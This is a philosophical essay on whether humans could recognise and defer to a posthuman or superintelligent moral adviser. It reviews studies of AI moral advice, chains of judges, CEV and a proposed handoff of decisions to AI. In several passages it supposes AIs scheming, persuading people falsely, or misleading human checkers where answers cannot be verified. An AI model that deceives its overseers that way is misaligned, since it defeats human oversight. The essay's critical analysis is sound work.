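Sarah McGrath makes the related point that there is no moral equivalent of an eye test. Nguyen observes that McGrath is asking for more than Cholbi, who wanted to know whether one person could find a good adviser for herself. McGrath wanted a check that people who disagree about morality would all accept. For posthumans, her requirement is often the relevant one, because a decision to give them authority would affect everybody. A conservative and a socialist might each find a posthuman adviser they trusted but never agree on which of the two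 to put in charge.

Cholbi (2018), in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, argues that moral experts need knowledge of moral theory to give expert advice. If he is right, anyone selecting an expert must first choose between moral theories, and a utilitarian and a Kantian would select different candidates.

Some philosophers are less pessimistic. In *Expecting moral philosophers to be reliable*, Andow (2015) responds to doubts about whether philosophers' intuitions are more reliable than novices' by arguing that philosophers receive enough feedback. They do find out quickly when colleagues think an example fails. But that feedback consists mainly of other people's judgements, so if the whole profession shared a mistake, its members could keep confirming it for each other.

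A posthuman could have a superb record on questions of fact. That record would be a good reason to trust it about facts, including those on which many moral disputes depend. It would be much weaker evidence that the posthuman has good judgement about what is worth having. Nguyen cites the philosopher Julia Driver's observation that signs of general rationality, such as an air of intelligence, are not closely correlated with moral expertise.

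The credentials problem may also explain why the idea of moral experts seems so odd. McGrath's *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011) presents this oddness as a difficulty for realists. If there are moral truths, some people presumably know more of them than others do, and relying on those people should be normal. Yet it seems strange to believe that euthanasia is wrong only because someone else says so, though it isn't strange to take a mechanic's word about an engine belt. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* compares moral deference to taking the word of a peer, someone no better placed to know than oneself. On that explanation, deference might stop seeming strange if the adviser were clearly better placed, but it is hard to find out whether an adviser is.

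### When the better mind disagrees

Without an independent check, people tend to judge a moral adviser by whether its verdicts match their own. This leads to a dilemma that Nguyen calls the agreement problem: whether a posthuman agrees with us or not, we never find out that it understands the good better than we do. If it says that cruelty is bad, we learn little, because we already thought so. If it says that parents should stop loving their own children more than other people's, many of us will conclude that it is mistaken or wicked.

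When a mind disagrees with us on a moral question, how much we should lower our confidence in it depends on how sure we are of our own answer. Suppose, using invented numbers, we think there is an even chance that a certain mind is reliable. A reliable mind answers about 95 per cent of yes-or-no moral questions correctly, and an unreliable one only half. We ask it a question on which we are 99 per cent sure of the answer. A reliable mind would disagree with us about 6 per cent of the time (0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.95), and an unreliable one 50 per cent of the time. So if the mind disagrees, our confidence in its reliability should drop from 50 to about 11 per cent. If we were only 60 per cent sure of the answer, our confidence should drop only to about 45 per cent.

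| How sure we were | The mind's answer | Chance that the mind is reliable | How sure we should now be of our view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Agrees | 65% | 99.6% |
| 99% | Disagrees | 11% | 97% |
| 60% | Agrees | 54% | 80% |
| 60% | Disagrees | 45% | 36% |

The dilemma is weak for questions we regard as open, because the adviser's agreement makes us noticeably more confident, and its disagreement should change our minds without doing much damage to its reputation. The dilemma is nearly as bad as it sounds for our firmest convictions, which is unfortunately where a radically better understanding of the good would differ from ours in the most important ways.

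The same arithmetic would also have led people with false convictions to keep them. An Athenian who was 99 per cent sure that slavery was natural, and heard a visitor condemn it, would have followed the rule by concluding that the visitor was probably a fool. He would have updated his beliefs correctly and still owned slaves, because the error was in his initial confidence, which he had no independent way to check.

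### How people recognise better judges anyway

People do sometimes recognise that another person understands something better than they do, so the dilemma must leave something out. Nguyen thinks it leaves out how two people come to agree. In one of his examples, an academic adviser keeps challenging a student's considered opinions with new arguments, and the student usually ends up finding them better than his own. The two end up agreeing, but the adviser held the shared view first each time, which is a reason to think the adviser is the better judge. In another example, a person's friend shares his moral intuitions and can explain them far better than he can.

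Reformers have often relied on values their audience already held. Around 1790, the abolitionist Thomas Clarkson travelled Britain collecting evidence against the slave trade. He and his allies circulated a diagram of the slave ship *Brookes*, showing people lying in rows with hardly any space between them. Viewers already thought such suffering was terrible, so they did not have to accept a new theory of value on his authority. Once they had seen the diagram, some of them could tell that Clarkson had understood the trade better than they had.

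Most adults have also been the lesser judge. A woman may take her mother's patience with a tiresome neighbour for weakness when she is twenty, but see it as kindness by forty and be able to say what she had missed, perhaps that the neighbour was lonely. Her mother's better judgement had looked to her like a worse one, and she would be rash to assume that this could never happen again.

People can recognise better moral understanding a little beyond what they can check themselves. Nguyen describes a man who knows he is bad at telling which jokes and costumes are racially offensive. When a friend tells him a Halloween costume is offensive, he believes it without seeing the problem himself, because the friend has shown good judgement in matters he can assess. By the same reasoning, a posthuman that was consistently wise about friendship, illness and regret might deserve some trust about goods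 that humans cannot experience.

This depends on moral skill in one area carrying over to others. Nguyen finds that plausible for people, who learn most of their morality together and in similar ways. It is a bigger assumption for a posthuman, because such a mind could have learned to give the answers humans approve of on familiar questions. Its good sense about friendship would then be weak evidence of what it would say on questions where no human has an opinion.

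In all these examples the learner eventually sees the point, or could at least judge the adviser on nearby questions. The student, for instance, follows the argument once he has heard it. If a posthuman's reasons were far too long for anyone to follow, it might be like the adviser in every other respect, but people could not recognise its better understanding as the student did, by following the argument.

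Nguyen worries that people use the moral sense they already have to decide whom to learn from. Someone whose moral sense is fairly sound can find a better judge, who then improves it further, but someone whose moral sense is corrupt will use it in the same way. A racist, for example, will be impressed by a more eloquent racist and feel he is learning from a superior mind. Nguyen calls the result a runaway echo chamber, and stresses that the person caught in it may be neither lazy nor closed-minded. He may have sought out criticism and weighed it carefully, but by faulty standards. If humans could choose among many posthuman advisers, as Forethought expects people to choose among AI ones, each person might find one that deepened his existing mistakes.

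### Strange values as a supposed sign of superiority

A much better understanding of the good might look bizarre to humans, but it does not follow that a bizarre moral view reflects a better understanding. Most baffling music is not by great composers, even though great composers have often baffled their first audiences.

Suppose there are 1,000 possible minds whose values differ from ours, and 10 of them understand the good better than we do. Nine of those 10 would seem very strange to us. Of the 990 that understand it worse, 891 would also seem very strange, because a value system can go wrong in many ways. If we then meet a very strange mind, the chance that it is one of the better ones is 9 in 900, or 1 per cent, the same as before we noticed the strangeness. Whatever the numbers, strangeness is evidence of better understanding only if it is more common among better minds than among worse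 ones. There is no obvious reason to expect that, since a mind that chose its values at random would be about as hard to understand as any mind could be.

Lu (2026) writes in *Meta-ethics and AI* that if AI's own ethics became "alien or even incomprehensible to humans", this would be a significant sign that superintelligence had emerged. In Lu's sense, an AI has its own ethics only if it can work out moral principles for itself, intends to act on them, and revises them when it finds inconsistencies.

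The argument depends mostly on these conditions. A machine that reasoned well about morality might reach some conclusions we found hard to follow, but we could not infer from our confusion that it reasoned well. Our confusion would also make the conditions harder to check, because someone has to understand at least some of a machine's reasons for revising its principles to see that they are good ones and that it is not just drifting.

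Lu supports the idea that an AI could have its own ethics by comparing two game-playing programs. Observers attributed Deep Blue's 1997 victory over the world chess champion to brute calculation and rules that people had supplied. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, found new strategies that professional players went on to study. In 2016 it played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that some commentators at first took for a mistake. People know the move was very good partly because AlphaGo won, but ethics has no equivalent of Go's final score, which both players accept. Lu also treats the fact that humans can learn from a machine's moral behaviour as part of the evidence that its ethics is really its own. That evidence would be missing if nobody could understand the machine's ethics, because people could hardly learn from it.

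Even if an incomprehensible ethics were a sign of superintelligence, it might still be wrong, since a very intelligent mind may have terrible goals. Lu does not recommend simply trusting that it is correct. A superintelligence might aim at something like spreading intelligence or stabilising galaxies, for reasons as far beyond humans as human morality is beyond ants, and Lu warns that relying on it too heavily could endanger human existence.

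Some people find such remote goals inspiring because they are remote. In *Human Purpose and Transhuman Potential* (2014), Ted Chu urges humanity to create "cosmic beings" and regards human happiness as worthwhile only if it serves this larger purpose. Blackford asks why anyone should adopt a goal that lies beyond human understanding, unless it contributes at least indirectly to something people already value. He doubts that it makes sense to say a goal has authority over us regardless of our desires. A moral realist will disagree about that, but would still need evidence that this particular goal is good, and the fact that it is hard to understand doesn't provide any.

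Strangeness should not count heavily against a mind. Ancient writers report that followers of Pythagoras refused to eat meat or beans, and their neighbours seem to have found both habits peculiar. Later authors, including Plutarch and Porphyry, gave reasons for sparing animals that a modern reader can follow, and many people now think the Pythagoreans were right to spare them. The reasons ancient writers suggested for avoiding beans have persuaded few people.

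## Tests a lesser judge could use, and what experiments show

A strange moral view might be an insight or a mistake, and because of the credentials problem, humans cannot find a qualified examiner to settle which. They could still test a mind that seemed to understand the good better than they do. They could check whether it agrees with them on cases they are sure of, follow its arguments step by step, or ask the people it persuades, years later, whether they still agree. They could also look at its record in fields where they can check the answers, or pass its claims along a chain of judges, each slightly better than the last. A merely persuasive mind, good at winning agreement whether or not it is right, might pass all five tests, though some would be harder than others.

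### Agreement on clear cases

Nearly everyone is sure that torturing a child for fun is wrong and that comforting a frightened child is good. A mind that disagreed would probably have terrible judgement, so asking about cases like these can catch minds that have gone badly wrong.

Passing is much less informative. To pass, a mind only has to know what people think, and a persuader needs to know that anyway. The text that language models learn from contains most of the obvious answers. Judges could invent new cases to stop a mind from repeating memorised answers, but a mind that could predict human reactions would pass those too.

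The result also depends on how the judges measure agreement. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a study led by Matthew Grizzard that compared two older models' predictions with the average ratings 940 people gave to 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations. The predictions correlated highly with the ratings but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations. A high correlation is possible despite such gaps, just as a teacher who gives every essay twenty marks too many can still rank the essays correctly.

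Agreement with people is least useful as a test where people might be wrong. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, researchers asked two models, 1,000 times each, whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing others. GPT-4o never answered yes, while o1-mini, a model that reasons before answering, did so 40.1 per cent of the time. The wording of the question may explain part of the difference, since small changes to a prompt can shift a model's answers a lot. Most people would refuse to push the man, so GPT-4o did better on agreement, though a utilitarian might say that o1-mini showed better moral judgment.

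### Arguments people can follow

If a mind can explain its conclusion in steps that people can check, they don't have to take its word for it. Checking the steps can expose contradictions, bad inferences and premises that hardly anyone would accept once stated plainly.

A persuader can mislead judges without making a false step, by leaving things out. A good barrister can often make a convincing case for either side using only true statements. Judges could therefore ask the same mind to argue for the opposite conclusion. If both arguments seemed equally good, the first one's persuasiveness would be little evidence that its conclusion was true.

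The test also works only if people actually follow the steps. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) studied this using everyday dilemmas. In one, someone agrees to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then finds it would fetch $300 online. In the first experiment, 189 people in Britain read GPT-4o's advice on six dilemmas and marked their own views on a 100-point scale from selfish to altruistic. Those who read advice favouring the selfish options answered about 13 points more selfishly than those who read altruistic advice. Whether the researchers attributed the advice to ChatGPT or to a man with a philosophy doctorate made no significant difference. In a dissertation, Wolff also found that both altruistic and selfish advice changed people's decisions, and that AI advice was as persuasive as human advice. If a model can push people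 towards either answer, its success in pushing them towards one is weak evidence that the answer is right.

Another of the experiments tested whether the reasons mattered. The 663 participants gave their view of a dilemma, tried a model called AdviceAI on other questions, and then read its recommendation to take the selfish option. With the recommendation, some got sensible reasons, some got a neutral restatement of the dilemma instead of reasons, and the rest got absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and might feel unappreciated if they sell for only $200.

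The sensible reasons were no more persuasive than no reasons. Participants in those two groups moved about 8 points towards the selfish option on average, while those given absurd reasons moved about 7 points the other way. Landes and colleagues think participants checked only that the advice seemed good enough and then deferred to it.

The stakes in these dilemmas were low, and participants had little reason to think hard about what to do with a stranger's laptop. A panel with a year to examine one argument would surely do better, but a posthuman's case for an unfamiliar good would also be much harder to examine than a case for breaking a promise to an uncle.

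### What high ratings measure

Researchers have also asked people to rate moral explanations by AI models against explanations by humans. The models are now several generations old, so the results are mostly out of date as evidence of what AI can do, but they still help show what such ratings can and cannot establish.

In 2023, Christian Terwiesch and two colleagues at the Wharton School compared ChatGPT's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who wrote the New York Times advice column The Ethicist. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's online journal, randomly chosen participants preferred the AI's advice 59.6 per cent of the time. Ethics professors and clergy could not tell whether it was more or less useful than Appiah's.

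In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues used simpler cases. They asked 68 undergraduates to explain why ten acts, such as robbing a man at gunpoint or wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, were or were not wrong. They then paired the best student answer on each act with the first answer that GPT-4 gave. A sample of 286 American adults compared the answers without knowing that AI had written any of them.

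Participants rated GPT-4's answers higher for intelligence, fairness, trustworthiness and virtue, among other qualities, but not for compassion. The gap was largest for intelligence, where the typical participant chose GPT-4's answer in three more of the ten pairs than the student's. After learning that a computer had written one answer in each pair, 80 per cent of participants identified the computer's answer more than half the time. They most often mentioned differences in word choice and length. GPT-4's answers averaged 405 characters, and the students' averaged 324.

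In 2025, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues again used The Ethicist for comparison in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. The raters found GPT-4o's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced.

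Raters may score an answer highly because it shows real insight into why robbery is wrong, or only because it sounds insightful, being fluent, orderly and a little longer than its rival. They see only the text, so they may not know which they are responding to. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a 2025 reply to Aharoni and colleagues, attributes the high ratings to style.

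Experimenters could measure the effect of style by having one writer put all the answers into the same plain prose. They could also rewrite poor moral reasoning in polished sentences and see whether its ratings rose, and by how much. For this second test they would first have to decide which reasoning was poor, which is easy when the subject is robbery but hard when it is a good that no human has experienced.

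Ratings also depend on who people think wrote the answer. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, collected answers to 60 scenarios from 30 people and two models of the GPT-3.5 family, then showed them to 153 other people. These judges identified the author correctly 64 per cent of the time for one model and 71 per cent for the other. They agreed less with answers they thought an AI had written, whoever had written them. But in the most troubling dilemmas, such as the footbridge, they agreed more with the AI's answers than with the human ones, and generally believed, wrongly, that a human had written the answers they liked. So prejudice could keep people from recognising a posthuman's insight, just as a polished style could lead them to credit it with insight it lacks.

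### Endorsement years later

Some persuasion wears off, as when a couple buy a share in a holiday flat after a three-hour sales talk and regret it within a week. Judges can therefore ask people for their opinion long after the persuader has gone. This can reveal claims that depended on pressure or charm, and advice that turned out badly by the standards of those who took it.

But people can be permanently persuaded of things that are false. Landes and colleagues cite an experiment in which short conversations with ChatGPT reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20 per cent on average, and the reduction had not changed significantly two months later. The conversations presumably brought people closer to the truth, but many participants had probably believed the conspiracy theories for much longer than two months.

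Suppose people later endorse 80 per cent of a wise adviser's novel claims and 70 per cent of a skilled persuader's (these numbers are invented). An adviser is equally likely to be either, and people later endorse its first five claims. Each endorsement multiplies the odds that the adviser is wise by 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14. Five endorsements multiply the odds by about 1.95, so the probability that it is wise rises from 50 to only about 66 per cent. If people endorsed four of the claims and rejected one, the probability would be about 53 per cent.

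A longer record would help. If people endorsed 92 claims out of 115, which is the wise adviser's rate, the probability would reach 95 per cent. But each claim would need years of testing in people's lives. The calculation also treats the endorsements as independent, though someone who has accepted an adviser's first ten claims may find the eleventh easier to accept, whether or not it is true.

We also don't know the two rates. If the persuader's claims also won endorsement 80 per cent of the time, no number of endorsements would help us tell the two apart. If they won it 90 per cent of the time, five endorsements in a row would lower the probability that the adviser was wise, to about 36 per cent. This could easily happen, because a persuader can choose claims that people will be glad to have believed, while a wise adviser may have to tell them things they never come to like. And if the advice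 changes people's values, as radical enhancement would, their later approval may reflect only that change.

### A record on questions with known answers

A posthuman that often gave wrong answers to questions people can check would have to be careless, ignorant or dishonest, and a mind that lied about a drug trial would be a poor guide to how to live. But a persuader could pass this test by misleading people only where they cannot check its answers.

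Judges could make the test harder by not revealing which answers they can check. They could also ask questions closer to the good, such as how a particular family will feel in ten years if it moves abroad, and wait to find out. A mind that was often right about such questions would understand a lot about what people find satisfying, but it might still be wrong about whether satisfaction matters most.

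People would also have to use the record. In an experiment with 490 participants, Landes and colleagues had AdviceAI give either helpful or useless advice before it advised on a moral dilemma. When one participant asked about teammates who weren't doing their share of a group project, the useless version recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants rated the quality of the useless version's advice at −33 on average, compared with 38 for the helpful version. Yet when both versions then gave the same sensible-looking advice on the dilemma, they were about equally persuasive.

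This is not entirely foolish, because a bad adviser can still give a good reason. But the same researchers found that recommendations with reasons swayed participants no more than recommendations without them. Participants seem to have ignored both the quality of the adviser and the reasons given, either of which could have justified changing their minds.

### A proof nobody had understood

In mathematics, people can confirm answers far beyond anything they can follow. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He produced it with the AI model Claude, and it consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Reading it at one line a second, without sleeping, would take more than six months.

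*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) explains how the proof's correctness was settled within a day. Experts had already vetted a formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors, and two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly the Mathlib statement. Several separately written checking programs then accepted the proof. One took less than 28 minutes, according to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026).

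KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) pointed out that nobody had understood the proof at that point. Even so, people did not have to trust whoever had found it, and eloquence could not have gotten a bad proof accepted, because the programs accept only valid steps.

Ethics has no such checker. To see why, consider a short argument about zoos.

1. It is wrong to keep an animal where it cannot live well.
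2. An elephant cannot live well unless it can walk long distances.
3. Elephants in city zoos cannot walk long distances.
4. So it is wrong to keep elephants in city zoos.

A program could confirm that the argument is *valid*, meaning that (4) must be true if (1) to (3) are. It could also check *consistency*. If a zoo director accepted the first three claims but denied the fourth, the program would detect the contradiction. It would not determine whether she should close the elephant house or give up one of the premises.

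The premises need support from somewhere else. Anyone can investigate (3) with a tape measure. Biologists can study what happens to elephants that hardly walk, which bears on (2), though they also need some idea of what a good life is for an elephant. The program could derive (1) from a more general moral principle, but then that principle would need support.

Mathematical proofs have unproved starting points too. Sutherland's checks showed that Alpöge's proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, but did not justify those axioms. Most mathematicians are content to use them, whereas moral philosophers often disagree about the premises of moral arguments.

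*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes a program, MedEthEx, that ran into this difficulty. It learned from a medical ethicist how to weigh four duties, including respecting a patient's autonomy and doing no harm, in cases such as a patient's refusal of treatment. It searched for a rule that explained all of the ethicist's verdicts. It could not learn from two trainers who disagreed, because it needed one definite answer for every case.

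Even stating (1) formally would be difficult. Experts could agree that Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis matches what mathematicians mean by it. To formalise (1), someone would have to define "live well", and much of the original disagreement would become a disagreement about that definition.

Checking part of an argument would still be useful. A program could make a posthuman list every moral premise it relied on, and could look for contradictions in its advice. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, a 2023 study, treats consistency as an uncontroversial requirement for a moral adviser. Consistency is only a minimum, since Gibbard's coherent Caligula would meet it. But if a posthuman derived a surprising conclusion from five premises that all seemed obviously true, and a program verified the million steps in between, people would have a strong reason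 to take the conclusion seriously. They could also decide that the conclusion was so hard to believe that one of the premises must be false, and no program could determine which response was right.

### A chain of judges

A person who cannot judge a posthuman may be able to judge someone slightly wiser than herself. That person could judge someone slightly wiser again, and so on up to the posthuman. Each judge has to recognise only slightly better understanding than their own, as the student did with his academic adviser. The test can expose mistakes that would impress a much less wise judge but that a nearly equal one would recognise.

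Its weakness is that errors accumulate. Suppose each link in a ten-link chain is sound with probability 0.95, and errors at different links are independent. The chance that all ten links are sound is then 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent. With a probability of 0.99 for each link, it is about 90 per cent. These numbers are also invented, and the table shows the same calculation for longer chains.

| Number of links | Each link sound with probability 0.95 | Each link sound with probability 0.99 |
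|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% |
| 50 | 8% | 61% |

Smaller steps should make each judgement easier, but they also make the chain longer. A chain of fifty links, each with a reliability of 0.99, is about as reliable as a chain of ten links at 0.95. So dividing each step into five helps only if it cuts the error rate per link to less than a fifth of what it was.

A persuasive mind only has to fool one judge near the top of the chain, because the judges below will pass on the mistake in good faith. The judges' errors may also be correlated. If the judges all learned from the same teachers or came from the same company, one persuasive argument might work on all of them.

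The "moral graph" study tried out something like the first link of such a chain. For *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) recruited 500 Americans representative in age, sex and political affiliation. Each chose one of three questions that someone might ask a chatbot, such as a Christian girl's request for advice about whether to have an abortion. GPT-4 then interviewed them about what the chatbot should pay attention to in its reply, and summarised each person's answers on a card. One value might be to help the girl make her own choice, and another to help her find people with more experience of life.

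GPT-4 also wrote short stories in which a person moved from one value to another. Participants read three of these stories and said whether the person had become wiser. "Wiser" meant that the new value clarified what had really mattered about the old one, or balanced it with something else that mattered. When a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The finished graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small loop. When participants saw where their own value was in the graph, 89 per cent thought its position was fair.

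The arrows can be combined. If one person judges A wiser than B, and another judges D wiser than A, then D gains some support over B, even though neither person compared D with B. The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, a method developed for ranking web pages, which counts this indirect support. In the abortion case, the value expressed most often by women who had had or considered an abortion was one the researchers called "informed autonomy". As more people took part, this value rose in the PageRank ranking but fell slightly in a simple count of votes. This suggests that a chain of such judgments can lead to people with relevant experience without anyone choosing the experts in advance. These women resemble Mill's competent judges in having faced the decision, though that does not guarantee that they judged it well.

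Klingefjord and colleagues hope that a superintelligence could one day add new values and arrows to such a graph, and that humans, or weaker AI systems that humans can evaluate, could check them. They found that combining judgements seemed to work for at least one step, and they call for more research on longer chains. All their participants were adults in one country, so the values they compared were much closer than human and posthuman values might be.

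Another problem is that GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, and the researchers acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. They could test this by having a model write equally skilful stories in which the same people move from the supposedly wiser value back to the other. If participants approved of those changes too, their votes would mostly measure how well the model could tell a story about someone growing wiser.

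## Whether humans should defer to a better moral understanding

If a posthuman mind passed every test people could devise, they would still have to decide how to treat it. They could believe whatever it told them about the good, let it act on its own judgement, or consult it as one adviser among several.

### Letting a superintelligence work out what is right

The best-known argument for deference comes from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). In Chapter 13, *Choosing the criteria for choosing*, he supposes that engineers can give a superintelligence any final goal and asks which one they should pick. No ethical theory has the support of most philosophers, so most philosophers must be wrong. Even engineers who picked the right theory could get the details wrong. If pleasure is the only good, for example, they would still need to know whether two exact copies of a brain state contain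 twice as much pleasure as one.

Bostrom would leave much of this thinking to a superintelligence. Under his principle of epistemic deference, we should defer to its opinion whenever feasible, because its beliefs will probably be more accurate than ours on most topics. It is less clear that this holds for ethics. In an earlier paper, *Ethical issues in advanced artificial intelligence* (Bostrom, 2006), he wrote that a superintelligence could easily surpass humans in moral thinking "to the extent that ethics is a cognitive pursuit". Someone who thinks that knowing the good depends partly on feeling or experience could defer to a superintelligence about physics but not about friendship.

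The simplest way to apply the principle is to tell the machine to do what is morally right and let it work out what that is. If it concluded that there were no moral truths, it could shut itself down or do what humans would want on reflection. Doing what is right could be disastrous for humans if it meant turning all matter into something that produces pleasure, so Bostrom also considers a less demanding instruction, to choose whichever morally *permissible* action humanity would prefer. This would help protect humans if morality rules out only a few actions, but not if the best action is the only permissible one.

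Engineers might try to avoid even this choice by telling the machine to do whatever they would have most reason to ask of it. But some philosophers think that people always have most reason to do what is morally best, and if they are right, the new instruction is as dangerous as the first. So people cannot hand over the whole problem, because they have to use the moral understanding they already have to decide which question the machine should answer.

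### What humanity would want

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) suggests asking the machine about people's wishes instead. In his example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. A friend who hands Fred box A has done what he asked but has not helped him.

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) extends this idea to all of humanity. The machine would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be and had developed further together. It would act only where it could predict these wishes and they largely agreed. It would weigh how strong and clear preferences were as well as how many people held them, so a strong, clear preference of 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused preference of 60 per cent.

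Bostrom thinks people with opposed views, such as a member of the Taliban and a Swedish humanist, could accept coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), because each expects better-informed people to share their view. They cannot both be right, though, and whoever is wrong may not accept the result. Bostrom also worries that if the machine consults only humans and acts only on broad agreement, a minority could prevent it from protecting animals or digital minds.

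Yudkowsky sorts improved wishes by how hard they would be to explain to the person today. Fred would agree at once that he wants box B. Other wishes might make sense to him only after years of education, and he would find some incomprehensible. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves would attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons we cannot grasp. Yudkowsky thinks this is probably a good reason to stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but not to fill everyone's life with them. He would give future selves we cannot understand a strong power to say "stop" and a much weaker power to say "do this".

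This is a sensible way to treat a posthuman's opinion about goods that humans cannot comprehend, provided that stopping does little harm, as with sparing the cheesecakes. But if the posthuman told doctors to stop treating a disease and could not explain why, obeying could kill as many people as following a mistaken order to do something.

### Which better self to follow

CEV assumes that there is a fact about what people would want under better conditions. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that there is always a single answer. *On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) examines the view that a thing is valuable for someone because an idealised version of that person would value it. Carlsmith imagines "galaxy Joe", an idealised version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy.

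Galaxy Joe's favourite world is full of light bouncing between tiny mirrored machines, which are computing something present-day Joe has no concept of. The computation probably isn't conscious, but galaxy Joe says it is a bit like happiness and mentions abstract jazz. Present-day Joe could create this world or a world of happy puppies, and galaxy Joe tells him that choosing the puppies would be a ridiculous mistake.

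On this view, the attitudes of Joe's ideal self *make* things valuable for him, so he has to ask whether galaxy Joe really is his ideal self, not whether galaxy Joe has discovered the truth. Different routes to full information might produce different galaxy Joes, just as a person's values can depend on whom she meets at twenty. Carlsmith also describes a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist may consider the novel brainwashing before she reads it, but afterwards she will think it enlightened her. It is hard to say whether her ideal self should have read it.

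Carlsmith considers three ways to choose the right procedure. The first is to use one that is best for everybody, such as acquiring full information. But facts alone do not tell a person how to resolve a conflict between two things she values for their own sake. The second is to use whichever procedure she now favours, though she may be undecided or favour a bad one. The third is to use the procedure she would favour once idealised, but this is circular. For example, if someone brainwashed her into caring only about paperclips, she would probably approve of the brainwashing.

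This is a serious problem for CEV, because programmers who chose different procedures might get different answers about what humanity wants. It is less of a problem where most procedures agree. For example, Carlsmith thinks hardly any plausible version of himself would want him to spend his life eating bricks. Moral realists have a better reply in principle, because they can say that the best procedure is the one that finds the moral truth. But realists who cannot recognise that truth independently will have just as much trouble choosing a procedure.

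Carlsmith treats idealised selves as advisers without final authority. He would trust a wiser, better-informed version of himself that he could still understand, but trust it less as it became more alien.

### The case for a handoff

By contrast, the handoff that Adelstein recommends in his June 2026 essay would give AI systems the final say on most high-stakes decisions. He wants them to think hard about philosophy and change their values when they find good reasons to, rather than simply copy human values. He sets six conditions for a handoff.

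1. *Alignment.* There is strong evidence that the AIs are not scheming, either from their behaviour when they could get away with misbehaving or from research into their inner workings.
2. *Philosophical aptitude.* They want to find moral truths, and they sometimes hold views that people don't. Surveys of professional philosophers could help to establish whether they are better at philosophy than the best humans.
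3. *No lock-in.* They are willing to revise their values and do not try to make their present ones permanent.
4. *Coherence.* Their preferences are stable and change only for good reasons.
5. *Intelligence.* They are clever enough for the decisions they will make, and immensely cleverer than humans before they take over most of them.
6. *Testing.* They have already made good decisions where less was at stake, such as in running a company, and have advised humans on important ones.

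The first and third conditions are in tension. Evidence about an AI's present motives may do little to predict the values it will have after centuries of reflection, and Adelstein wants those values to change. The fourth condition is supposed to ensure that they change only for good reasons, but after the handoff it will mostly be the AIs who judge which reasons are good.

Adelstein ranks three kinds of future. In an optimal world, the AIs pursue the right values. In a compromise world, they pursue a fair compromise between reasonable values. For example, if half of humanity would conclude on reflection that more total happiness is always better, supporters of that view would get half the seats in an imaginary parliament of moral theories. In an unguided world, nobody steers the future by any particular set of values, much as now. He guesses that a compromise world has less than 10 per cent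 of the value of an optimal one, and an unguided world less than 10 per cent of the value of a compromise one. He expects a successful handoff to lead to an optimal world if moral realism is true and a compromise world if it is not. Without a handoff, he expects an unguided world.

The gaps are so large partly because plausible theories disagree about what an optimal world would be. For example, one population might have 1,000 people with a welfare of 2 each, and another 100 people with a welfare of 10 each. If only total welfare matters, the larger population is better, by 2,000 to 1,000. On critical-level theories, adding a life makes the world better only if the person's welfare is above a certain level. If that level is 5, the larger population scores −3,000 and the smaller one scores 500.

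If Adelstein's guesses are right, even a small chance of an optimal world could be worth a large risk. Suppose an optimal world scores 100 and an unguided world scores 1. If a failed handoff scores 0, a handoff is the better bet as long as its chance of producing an optimal world is above 1 per cent. But if failure scores −10, the chance has to be above 10 per cent, and if failure scores −100, above about 50 per cent. Failure could be that bad, as the example of the two populations shows, because AIs that sincerely adopted the wrong theory might fill the universe with lives that are worse than nothing under the right one.

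### Lock-in or drift

Some people fear that reflective AIs would end up with alien values. In response, Adelstein lays out four ways the far future could go. Humans could remain in charge, perhaps with AI advisers. AIs could take control and lock in something like present human values. AIs could take control without anyone guiding their values. Or reflective AIs could take control, as he recommends.

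1. Over very long periods, human values will either stay roughly the same or change a great deal.
2. They will stay the same only if someone locks them in, which would be terrible.
3. If they change a great deal, they will end up alien to us, whoever is in charge.
4. So alien values are not a special drawback of handing off to reflective AIs.

To support (2), Adelstein asks readers to imagine the ancient Egyptians forcing their values on every later society. This is a persuasive argument against hoping that people in a million years will think as we do. But societies can lock in a few things and leave the rest open. Germany's 1949 constitution forbids amendments that remove its protection of human dignity, and Germans have changed their minds about a great deal since then. Adelstein replies that locking in a mistake would be worst on the most important moral questions. That is a good reason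 to lock in very little, but only a weak reason against a permanent ban on torture.

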